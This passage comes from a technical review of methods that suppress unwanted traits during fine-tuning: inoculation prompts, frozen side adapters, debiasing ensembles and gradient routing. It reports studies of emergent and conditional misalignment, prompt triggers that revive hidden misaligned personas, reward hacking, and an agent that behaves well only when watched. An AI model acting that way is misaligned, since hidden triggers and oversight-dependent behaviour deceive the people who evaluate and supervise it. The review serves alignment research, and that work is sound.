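Six setups are too few to rule out a modest difference. The test also measured only suppression, so matched data might still help or hurt retention. A bigger limitation is that the unmatched collections were very varied. A module trained on rewritten UltraChat conversations has probably learned to give harmful answers to many kinds of question. Riché and colleagues did not test modules trained on narrower collections. Askin's group found that the kind of request affects the spread of misalignment more than the topic does, so a module trained only on bad advice might cover advice on a new topic better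 than it covers misleading summaries.

### Changes to the network during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning changes the network so much that a frozen module stops producing the unwanted behaviour, the error returns and the main model starts to learn the behaviour.

This seems to have happened to one of the security vectors, the frozen adapters that Zhou and colleagues used to protect Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained this adapter at a learning rate of 0.001, then fine-tuned the model on the invented profiles and 100 harmful examples at several rates. At most of these rates, the adapter kept harmfulness at its lowest level, even over many passes through the data. At 0.005 the model became more harmful, though much less harmful than without the adapter.

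Zhou and colleagues suspected that the adapter's training had not included such large changes to the network. The two-level stage of that training prepares the adapter for changing weights, but perhaps only for changes about as large as those that occur in that stage. They trained a new adapter at a rate of 0.005, and it was effective at that rate.

The repair is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the higher learning rate may also have made the adapter itself learn the harmful behaviour more strongly. The test used only 20 harmful requests, so each answer changed the harmfulness rate by 5 percentage points. The higher learning rate also made training unstable and the model worse at following instructions, so a developer would have other reasons to avoid it.

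Inoculation adapters have no two-level stage to prepare them for changes in the network. Riché and colleagues mostly trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 and report no comparison across rates.

A developer can check for this failure by detaching the module at intervals and measuring how well the main model alone predicts held-out examples of the unwanted behaviour. The loss with the module attached would be misleading, because it stays low if the main model learns the behaviour in place of a failing module.

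### Traits that depend on the training context

The main model always trains with the module but is deployed without it, so anything it learned to do only when the module was present may disappear at deployment, including the wanted trait. Most of the evidence on this comes from inoculation prompts, because a researcher can easily put a prompt back and see which behaviours return.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a trait conditionalised to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the trait is substantially stronger with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. To measure this separately from real inoculation, they trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They confirmed that these prompts don't elicit the traits, so the prompts shouldn't make the training answers less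 surprising. If a trait is still weaker without the sentence, the model has probably tied the trait to it.

They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, so the model had no fixed wording to depend on. The table shows how strong they judged the evidence to be in each of seven setups.

| Training data | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Rephrasing restores suppressed traits | A fixed inoculation prompt also suppresses the wanted trait |
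|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programming problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Moderate | Inconclusive | Moderate |

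When the data taught both French and playfulness, a fixed prompt requesting playfulness suppressed both. Replacing that prompt with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. In most other setups, rephrasing brought back much of the unwanted trait too. Even a change between two bland prompts can matter. Emergent misalignment from insecure code fell significantly when training used Qwen's default system prompt and testing used "You are a helpful assistant".

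Each result comes from a single training run, and the effect didn't appear in every setup. In the Spanish setup, irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over better to general conversation. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation prompts selectively suppress the unwanted trait when they work well, but that the change of prompt can cause part of the measured effect. They couldn't determine how large that part is.

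The formula from Wichers and colleagues can be extended to show how this affects the scores, although nobody has tested the extension. Let $e$ be the share of the unwanted trait that the prompt or module already supplies during training, and $k$ the share of new learning that survives its removal. If the prompt or module supplies none of the wanted trait, and $k$ is the same for both traits, then

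$$\text{suppression} = 1 - k(1-e), \qquad \text{retention} = k$$

With $e = 0.8$ and $k = 1$, suppression is 0.8 and retention is 1. If only half the learning survives ($k = 0.5$), suppression rises to 0.9 and retention falls to 0.5. A higher suppression score can therefore mean that the model has tied everything it learned to the training context. For an irrelevant prompt or adapter, $e$ is zero, so the suppression score is $1-k$, which directly measures conditionalisation.

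### Conditional misalignment

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in ways that seem to prevent emergent misalignment, then put cues from the training data into the test questions. The last two columns show how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Cue in the test | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
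| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | GPT-4o | A fishing trip in place of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chat examples | GPT-4o | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.4% |
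| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A remark about preparing class materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

When the cue was present, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to food or code, as in ordinary emergent misalignment. If a feature such as fish marks the bad examples in a mixed dataset, a model can lower its loss by learning to behave badly only when that feature is present.

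In the control experiment by Betley's group, presenting insecure code as course material seemed to prevent broad misalignment. According to the last row, GPT-4.1 had still learned some misalignment from this data, but showed it only when the question resembled the training requests. GPT-4o showed almost none, even on such questions.

Inoculation prompts also left triggers for misalignment. GPT-4.1 learned insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Afterwards, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" made it misaligned, although they had no such effect on the original model. Under some prompts, the misalignment rate reached 31%.

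Another experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time without the prompt. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the uninoculated model's. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only wording close to that prompt triggered the persona, so the range of triggers seems to depend heavily on the prompt used.

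Training a model on its own answers reduced conditional misalignment. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that requested them. Restoring that prompt made 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned when Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, but only 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the latter case, harmless variants of the prompt had no effect. In a follow-up with two other models, conditional misalignment increased with the loss on the training data, as the error-based account predicts, because a model has less to learn from answers it would have given anyway.

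Dubiński and colleagues also credit reasoning traces, the written working that precedes an answer, with reducing conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rate fell to 6.3% even when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers and the empty tags that had enclosed it. So the reasoning accounts for only about 3 of the 15 points.

### Evidence for where each trait belongs

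Dymkiewicz and colleagues blame these triggers on the lack of examples showing how the model should behave without the inoculation prompt. In their stratified method, the clean examples show this under four kinds of prompt: neutral requests, unrelated facts, instructions to do the opposite, and orders to ignore the inoculation prompt.

The method was tested in five setups for leakage, which is how often the unwanted trait appears under prompts that don't ask for it. On average, leakage fell to the level of a model trained only on clean data. Using a single neutral prompt on the clean examples reduced leakage only modestly. Varying the prompts reduced it further, even under kinds of prompt absent from the clean examples. Repeating a pool of clean examples as small as 1% of the dataset reduced leakage, but retention reliably improved only with a larger number of distinct examples.

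The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the unwanted trait. To restrict access to the trait, Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password, a rare token, to the prompt on the bad examples and gave the clean examples a wrong password or none. The trait then appeared mostly with the correct password, which a developer can block. In some setups, though, the password also brought back part of the trait under a neutral prompt.

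### Hidden triggers after training with an adapter

Riché and colleagues argue that there is a principled reason to expect their method to remove unwanted traits and not merely hide them, because a user can type a prompt but can't attach an adapter. Whatever the main adapter learned to do only in the module's presence should stay inactive once the module is removed.

The search for triggers covered three setups where inoculation prompts leave them: French with capitals, French with reckless sports advice, and advertising with reckless sports advice. Each model answered each of 48 questions 40 times under each kind of system prompt. Some prompts negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure or shared its keywords, while others mentioned the subject of the training data. None contained a request for the unwanted trait.

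All these kinds of prompts brought back unwanted traits in models trained with an inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues found no triggers after training with the plain adapter. GIA left a few weak triggers in the setup with capitals, and CGIA left clearer ones in both French setups. Even CGIA's triggers were much weaker than the ones inoculation prompts left.

The gates may explain this. They respond to the text, so any unwanted learning where they close may become tied to features of the text that a user can reproduce.

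A prompt can also make the original model misbehave, so a high rate after training doesn't prove that training created a trigger. Riché and colleagues define the strength of a trigger prompt $P$ as

$$[U_{\text{trained}}(P) - U_{\text{trained}}(N)] - [U_{\text{original}}(P) - U_{\text{original}}(N)]$$

where $U$ is the rate of unwanted behaviour and $N$ is a neutral prompt. Suppose a prompt raises the rate from 2% to 12% in the trained model and from 1% to 9% in the original. Its strength is then only 2 percentage points. They plot the uncorrected rates, however, and leave this comparison to the reader.

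The probes are a fairer test of prompts than of adapters. Most of them imitate an inoculation prompt that the adapter-trained models never saw, so these models' lack of response is unsurprising. Prompts about the subject of the training data are more informative because every method used that data. In the setup with poetic prose, the model's answers to prompts about creative writing were slightly more poetic after training with the adapter than before, so these prompts may act as a mild trigger.

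Models trained with any of these adapters still show the unwanted trait when directly prompted for it. Training on clean data has a similar but smaller effect, so Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens refusals in general.

### The automated audit

Handwritten probes can miss triggers their writers didn't think of, so the researchers also ran an automated search on the two setups with reckless sports advice. They used Petri, an auditing tool, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The auditor held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of four models, one trained with no protection, one with an inoculation prompt, one with the plain adapter and one with GIA. The researchers took the 50 user prompts that drew the most harmful behaviour from each model, pooled them and tested every model on the full pool.

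These prompts did not make the models trained with the plain adapter or GIA significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that hidden triggers are absent or much reduced. A failed search can't rule out a trigger, and this one covered only two setups, with one answer per pooled prompt. None of the pooled prompts came from CGIA, which left the clearest triggers of the three adapter methods. The auditor was also told to look for harm outside the subject of the training data, whereas Dubiński and colleagues found their triggers by moving test questions closer to that subject.

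### Whether a prompt could replace the adapter

Even after the side module is detached, a prompt might trigger the unwanted behaviour if it happens to produce activations like the module's, even if nothing like that prompt appeared in training. This is because the main adapter responds to the activations that the side module has changed, and a prompt can change activations too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that prompts are more likely to bring back suppressed behaviour when they produce activations similar to those under the inoculation prompt, and that similar wording was an incomplete predictor.

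The unrelated adapters that weakened both traits make this possibility more serious. They may have done so because the main model associated the traits with the adapter's presence. If so, a model that learned from reckless financial advice with a capitals adapter attached might become more reckless when a user asks for capitals. No published experiment has tested this.

Reattaching the side module would be a more direct test. If the main adapter increases harmful answers much more with the module attached than without it, some of what the adapter learned depends on the module. The comparison should use log-odds, because the module alone may already push harmful answers close to 100%. A researcher could then search for prompts that reproduce the module's activations.

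### Reinforcement learning

The adapter experiments all used fixed training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An attached side module therefore also changes which answers the model tries.

Suppose a model can solve a task honestly and score 0, or fool the grader and score 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the combined model cheats. When training uses fixed answers that always cheat, the gradient that raises the main model's logit for cheating is $1-p$. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the average gradient is $p(1-p)$, because the model can learn from cheating only when it cheats.

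| Probability of cheating | Push with fixed answers | Push in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.010 |

When fine-tuning uses fixed answers, a module that raises the probability of the unwanted behaviour from 5% to 90% removes most of the pressure on the main model to learn it. In reinforcement learning, the same module nearly doubles that pressure at first, and a weaker module that raises the probability only to 50% multiplies it by about five. The main model may still learn less of the behaviour over a long run, because going from 90% to 99% takes a change of 2.4 in log-odds, whereas going from 5% to 99% takes 7.5.

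One possible remedy is to generate answers without the module and attach it only for the update. Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar method for prompts, called recontextualisation, which generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The example suggests a problem with doing this for adapters when training subtracts the average score from each answer's score, as many algorithms do. Without a further correction for the mismatch between the two models, the module's prediction cancels out of the average push, which stays at 0.048, the same as without the module.

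Preventative steering failed in one reinforcement-learning experiment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 school maths problems using GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Some runs used preventative steering with an "evil" vector. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over three runs.

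| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 90.7% |
| With steering, coefficient 1 | 66.0% |
| With steering, coefficient 5 | 38.3% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 91.0% |

The weaker vector prevented any improvement, and the stronger one left the model much worse than before training. Results varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation was about 10 points for both coefficients), but the gap from ordinary training is far larger. In supervised fine-tuning, a coefficient of 5 had reduced emergent misalignment by about 97% on average in a 7-billion-parameter model, without harming performance on harmless tasks.

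A likely reason is that the steered model rarely produced correct answers to reward. The training generated four answers per problem. If each had a 5% chance of being right, 81% of the problems would have had no correct answer. The maths data contained no unwanted behaviour, so the experiment measures only how much steering harms performance, not how well it suppresses such behaviour.

The inoculation prompt did no harm, perhaps because the model kept solving the problems properly despite the instruction to be evil. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic also used prompts at a much larger scale, in production reinforcement learning, and reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%.

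Nobody has published a test of frozen adapters in reinforcement learning. An adapter trained on egregiously misaligned conversations could prevent learning, as the vector did, or leave the model able to do the task, as the prompt did. A developer could get an early indication of which is more likely by attaching the adapter before training and counting how many of the model's answers still earn a reward.

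## How large the side module should be

A side module has to be able to learn the unwanted behaviour and, ideally, not much else. Suppose the training data contain two independent clues to the right answer, a shortcut worth $s$ in log-odds and a genuine clue worth $r$. If the module learns a fraction $\alpha$ of the shortcut and a fraction $\beta$ of the genuine clue, then in a product of experts the main model learns the rest:

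$$\text{shortcut: } (1-\alpha)\,s \qquad\qquad \text{genuine clue: } (1-\beta)\,r$$

With two classes, $s = 2.2$ means the shortcut alone justifies 90% confidence, and $r = 3$ means the genuine clue alone justifies 95%. A weak module that learns only half the shortcut leaves the main model 75% confident from the shortcut alone. A strong module that learns the whole shortcut and 80% of the genuine clue leaves the main model only 65% confident from the genuine clue.

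Enlarging a module tends to raise both fractions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A good size therefore exists only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task, so that $\alpha$ gets close to 1 while $\beta$ is still small.

Many of the debiasing modules described so far avoid this problem because they receive only part of the input, such as the hypothesis. That works only if the developer already knows the shortcut. Several groups have instead limited the module's size or its training data, hoping it would learn whatever shortcuts were easy.

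### Small networks

The small language model that Sanh and colleagues used was TinyBERT, which has two layers and about 4 million parameters. Their main model, BERT, has 110 million. They trained TinyBERT on all of MNLI, froze it and trained BERT in a product with it. These are the accuracies, averaged over six runs:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailments | HANS, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
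| BERT alone | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT after the product | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| BERT after the product plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

TinyBERT classified nearly every HANS pair as entailment, so it had learned the word-overlap shortcut without anyone specifying it. Using it as the side module raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.8%, about the same gain as with a module built from word-overlap features, but lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3 points. Adding the ordinary loss at a weight of 0.3 recovered 2 of those points and reduced HANS accuracy only slightly, to 67.9%.

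On question answering, the same kind of module lowered BERT's score on ordinary SQuAD from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised its score on the adversarial version only from 54.0 to 54.9. Adding the ordinary loss raised the scores to 86.5 and 56.8. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the module, TinyBERT, had picked up more useful information on this task. TinyBERT scored only 41.1 on SQuAD by itself, so a module can do badly at a task and still have learned things that the main model needs.

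They also varied the module's size from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As it grew, BERT's accuracy on HANS non-entailments rose, while its accuracy on MNLI fell, slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest module, BERT scored 97% on non-entailments, 3% on entailments and 28% on MNLI. The two HANS scores average 50%, the same as guessing, and the MNLI score is worse than guessing.

A score below chance means the main model had learned to predict against the right answer. In the formula, this happens when $\beta$ exceeds 1, because the module is more confident on the training examples than its real ability justifies. The module had already seen those examples during its own training, so some of its confidence probably came from memorisation.

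### Small samples

Utama and colleagues kept the module at full size and limited its training data. For MNLI, they trained a copy of BERT for three passes on 2,000 of the 392,000 examples, then used it to make predictions on examples outside that subset.

The idea came from a test in which researchers created an artificial shortcut by adding a label code to 30% of the MNLI examples and making it correct in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT was almost always right when the code was right and almost always wrong when the code was wrong, so it had learned the shortcut before the task. But a single pass over 5,000 examples produced a module that gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4. More passes over fewer examples made it confident.

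The developer can choose the sample size and the number of passes without any test data on which the shortcut fails. Utama and colleagues looked for a module that was 60% to 70% accurate on training examples it had not seen and more than 0.9 confident in over 90% of its predictions. Such a module is much more confident than it is accurate, so by the arithmetic of partial fits it should push the main model too far against the shortcut.

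Their results on pairs of questions from Quora fit that prediction. The task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and the challenge set consists of pairs that share most of their words. After training with the product, BERT's F1 score on the challenge set's non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.4, but its score on the duplicates fell from 48.7 to 44.1. On ordinary data, the score for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4. Some of that loss is normal when a model gives up the shortcut, and nobody has checked how much of it a calibrated module would avoid.

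On MNLI, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, about 2 points lower than with a module that covers only word overlap. Gradually weakening the module during training raised accuracy to 81.9%. On fact-checking, accuracy barely fell, from 85.6% to 85.4%.

Utama and colleagues trained ten modules on different samples to see what they learned. One only guessed, so it could be discarded at once. The other nine were 61% to 65% accurate overall. They scored 79% to 85% on examples that a word-overlap classifier gets right, and 56% to 59% on the rest. On examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right they scored 72% to 77%, and on the rest 48% to 50%. The modules therefore relied on both shortcuts, but they did much better than chance where either one failed, so they had probably learned something about the real task too.

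A side module that covers several shortcuts at once can improve accuracy on other datasets more than one that covers a single shortcut. With the method that gives the main model less confident targets, a module for word overlap alone lowered accuracy by about half a point on two of four other inference datasets, while the small-sample module raised it on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

### Training both models together

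A frozen small model doesn't always work. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) tried the same recipe as Sanh's group with their own small models in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. The results were always poor and sometimes close to chance. They had deliberately picked small models that did well on their own, and they think these models had learned far more than the shortcut.

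The difference in accuracy between the side module and the main model may matter more than the difference in size. In recognising animals in photographs, Clark's small model reached about 81% accuracy alone, 10 points below the main model. TinyBERT was 18 points below BERT on MNLI, and Utama's modules were about 20 points below. The tasks differ too much to draw a general rule from these results.

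Clark and colleagues solved the problem by training the small and large models together. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{combined}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{small}}$$

where the second term measures the small model's predictions by themselves. If the small model learns the shortcut, both terms fall. If the large model learns it instead, only the first does. Patterns that are too complex for the small model are left to the large one.

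One method keeps both models from learning the same clue by refitting the last layer of each model separately to predict the labels. A clue that both models have learned then counts twice when their predictions are multiplied. If a clue justifies 90% confidence and each model gives it 90%, the normalised product is 98.8% (with two equally common classes). This overconfidence raises the loss, which training can lower by removing the clue from one of the models.

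The table compares this method with a frozen module designed for the known shortcut. The digits' background colour usually matches the label. The MNLI column for failed shortcuts uses examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Data | Shortcut fails: ordinary | Both trained together | Designed module | Ordinary data: ordinary | Both trained together | Designed module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
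| Coloured digits | 67.8 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| VQA-CP | 57.7 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 |
| MNLI | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 76.9 |
| Animals | 78.4 | 80.0 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 78.4 |

Joint training lowers scores on ordinary data much less than the designed module does, but for MNLI and the animals it also improves them less where the shortcut fails. Clark and colleagues say that the small model may have captured only part of the shortcut. The large gain on VQA-CP should be read with caution, because that test rewards over-correction. The VQA-CP result also relies on using the small model after training to rule out answers to which it assigns almost no probability. Without that step, the score is 66.1.

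The side module must have less capacity than the main model. When Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both, the results were often worse than with no debiasing, and the supposedly weaker model often did as well as the main one on ordinary data. In their animal experiment, the small model was a branch off the main network. Branching after the first block of layers worked best, branching after the second worked slightly less well, and branching after the third hurt performance. On MNLI, branching at BERT's third or sixth layer gave no benefit, possibly because even BERT's lower layers already capture a lot of information.

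### Keeping other skills out of an adapter

Low rank limits an adapter differently from the way small size limits a network. TinyBERT does poorly on the real task because it has learned little about language. A rank-1 adapter builds on what the large network has already learned, and may only need to activate an existing behaviour. Utama's full-size copy of BERT is therefore a closer parallel to an adapter than TinyBERT is. The choice of training examples probably affects what an adapter learns more than its rank does.

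The base-model experiment by Riché and colleagues shows how a developer can control this without shrinking the module. They attached a temporary instruction-following adapter while training the side module on sycophancy, which applies the side-module method to the side module itself. In the notation above, the adapter lowers $\beta$ without lowering $\alpha$.

In that setup, only the inoculation adapter and its two gated versions suppressed any sycophancy, and they suppressed only part of it. Riché and colleagues don't report a run without the temporary adapter, so its contribution is unknown. The method also requires examples of the skill the developer wants to keep out of the module. In the French sports case, the side module's conversations were in English, so it had little opportunity to learn French.

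A frozen module can't adjust as the main adapter changes the network around it. One of the researchers said informally that they had tried letting the module keep training in one setup, at a lower learning rate than the main adapter. They recalled that suppression hardly improved and retention fell significantly.

The loss of retention makes sense because, without gradient masks, a trainable module can learn some of the wanted behaviour, and removing the module then removes that behaviour too. A low learning rate for the module may not prevent this. A new LoRA adapter starts with $B = 0$, so its matrix $A$ receives no gradient at first, while both matrices of the trained module can change from the first step. The module could therefore take a larger share of the early learning than its learning rate suggests.

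### Rank

We found no published experiment that systematically varies the rank of a frozen side module. Riché and colleagues used rank 32 in all nine setups, and Askin and colleagues used it in their study of emergent misalignment, so it seems to be a convention in this area.

How strongly an adapter acts depends on a scaling constant as well as its rank. Both groups used a version of LoRA that multiplies the adapter's output by $\alpha_{\text{LoRA}}/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha_{\text{LoRA}}$ is a constant the developer chooses. Riché's group set this constant to 16 and Askin's set it to 64, which gives multipliers of 2.8 and 11.3 at the same rank.

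There is some evidence on the rank of the adapter that a developer keeps. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code with adapters of four ranks. The first column of results below is the misaligned share of all answers to unrelated questions. The second is the misaligned share of coherent prose answers only, because models trained on code often answer in code.

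| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, misalignment was about 0.3%. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses a general tendency towards misalignment that the model already has. With more capacity, the model can learn the narrow skill without the general tendency.

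The evidence for this trend has limits. Each rank had only one training run, and models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment at any rank. Every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, even when the learning rates differed, so the researchers attribute the trend to the overall amount of learning and not to rank alone. The trend also depends on the data. Training on bad medical advice made about 25% of answers misaligned with a rank-32 adapter and 22% with full fine-tuning.

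If the explanation is right, a low-rank side module trained on insecure code might be more useful than a high-rank one, because it would carry the general tendency that the developer wants to keep out of the main model. Rank might matter less for modules trained on openly harmful text, such as the rewritten conversations that Riché and colleagues used. A researcher could test this by varying the side module's rank while keeping the main adapter's rank fixed, since changing the main adapter's rank changes how much misalignment there is to suppress. The modules would also have to elicit the unwanted behaviour equally strongly before the main training. Otherwise, the effects of differences in strength could be mistaken for effects of rank.

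### What remains in the main model

Mendelson and Belinkov used a probe, a simple classifier that takes another model's internal activations as input, to show that debiased models still represent the shortcut. They froze each trained BERT, collected the vector from which it predicts the label, and trained a linear classifier on those vectors to detect a feature of the input. One such feature was whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Half the examples had this feature, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

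Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may succeed only after a lot of training. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers to someone who has the vectors. The probe trains on the answers sent so far and predicts the next batch, and good predictions make that batch cheaper to send. The compression score is

$$C = \frac{\text{bits needed when guessing}}{\text{bits needed with the probe}}$$

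A higher score means the feature is easier to extract, and a score of 1 means the probe doesn't help. For about 18,500 yes-or-no answers, guessing takes about 18,500 bits, and a score of 3.2 means the probe reduces this to about 5,800.

These are the scores for word overlap in models trained on MNLI, with accuracy on the corresponding HANS non-entailments:

| Model | Compression | HANS |
|---|---|---|
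| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product with frozen TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Product, both trained together | 4.2 | 73.1% |
| Reweighting with frozen TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% |

All the debiased models in the table were more robust than the ordinary one, and word overlap was easier to extract from them. For the frozen product, which is the closest match to an inoculation adapter, the difference is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3). In a separate and more convincing test, the shortcut became progressively easier to extract as Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the reweighting.

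Across three datasets and three features, robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven comparisons. The exception was negation words on MNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant by itself at the 5% level. On SNLI, two debiased models were more robust than the ordinary model despite slightly lower compression for word overlap, so greater robustness doesn't always come with higher compression. Scores for nine other linguistic properties hardly changed, so the representations didn't become richer in general.

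The probe shows that the main model represents word overlap, but not whether the model still treats overlap as a sign of entailment. The HANS scores suggest that this tendency had weakened. Absorption can therefore change how the main model uses a feature without keeping the feature out of it.

Nobody appears to have run the same test on a model trained with an inoculation adapter, and the result would be harder to interpret because a language model needs some representation of harmful behaviour to recognise it or refuse to help with it. Drake and Eberstadt's classifier used activations from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had received no harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the misaligned answer above the aligned one in about 89% of pairs.

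A successful probe for recklessness would therefore be weak evidence that the protected model had learned it, unless the probe scored higher on that model than on the original. A more informative test would take the protected model, the original model and a model trained on clean data, fine-tune each on a few reckless examples with no side module attached, and compare how quickly they become reckless. If the protected model changed fastest, the side module would have hidden some of the unwanted learning instead of preventing it.

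## Gradient routing and trainable quarantine regions

A frozen side module has to contain the unwanted behaviour before the main training starts. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), instead lets the removable part learn it from the training data. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a part of the network as the quarantine region, often by adding new neurons.
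2. Label some of the training examples that show the unwanted behaviour.
3. Train on all the data. The whole network makes every prediction, but the labelled examples update only the quarantine region.
4. Delete the region.

The mask acts only on the backward pass, when training works out how to change each weight. Let $a$ be the outputs of a layer and $m$ a list of zeros and ones chosen for the current example. The next layer receives

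$$m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

where "stop" returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the prediction stays the same. On the way back, no gradient reaches a neuron whose mask value is 0. Values between 0 and 1 weaken an update, and negative ones reverse it.

### Removing knowledge from language models

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on a model with 28 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons to some layers, routed the gradients from selected words in the labelled stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few steps of fine-tuning on other stories then repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

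When every forest story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data gave the result that was hardest to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed.

The researchers also tried DEMix, an older method that gives each subject its own expert and runs only one expert per layer on each example. When any labels were missing, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the other expert had been trained on the unlabelled forest stories and on far more text overall.

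A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and 20 steps on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. Repeating two examples is a weak attempt at relearning virology, so this comparison favoured the method. When the researchers retrained on the ordinary training mixture instead, the loss on virology text stayed about 0.1 above its original value, while the loss on web text almost recovered.

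### The absorption hypothesis

If a developer has labels, deleting the labelled examples is simpler than routing them. Routing is worth the trouble only if it also catches unwanted behaviour in examples that have no label. Cloud and colleagues call their explanation of how this happens absorption. They use the word for a mechanism, not just an outcome. Their hypothesis has three parts:

1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
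2. Those features also help with predictions on related examples that nobody routed, which reduces the error on them.
3. With less error left, the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features.

DEMix's failure supports the second part. Its forest expert isn't used for predictions on unlabelled stories, so it can't reduce the error on those stories.

Another experiment supports the first part. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

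### Reinforcement learning with 1% oversight

Cloud and colleagues also tested routing on an agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares, one containing a diamond and another a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond. In most episodes, the training process detected that the agent had reached one of these two squares, but not which one. The agent could see whether each square was under oversight, so it could learn to go to the diamond only under oversight.

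Ordinary training with a penalty for observed ghosts produced exactly that. The agent avoided ghosts under oversight and went to nearby ghosts otherwise.

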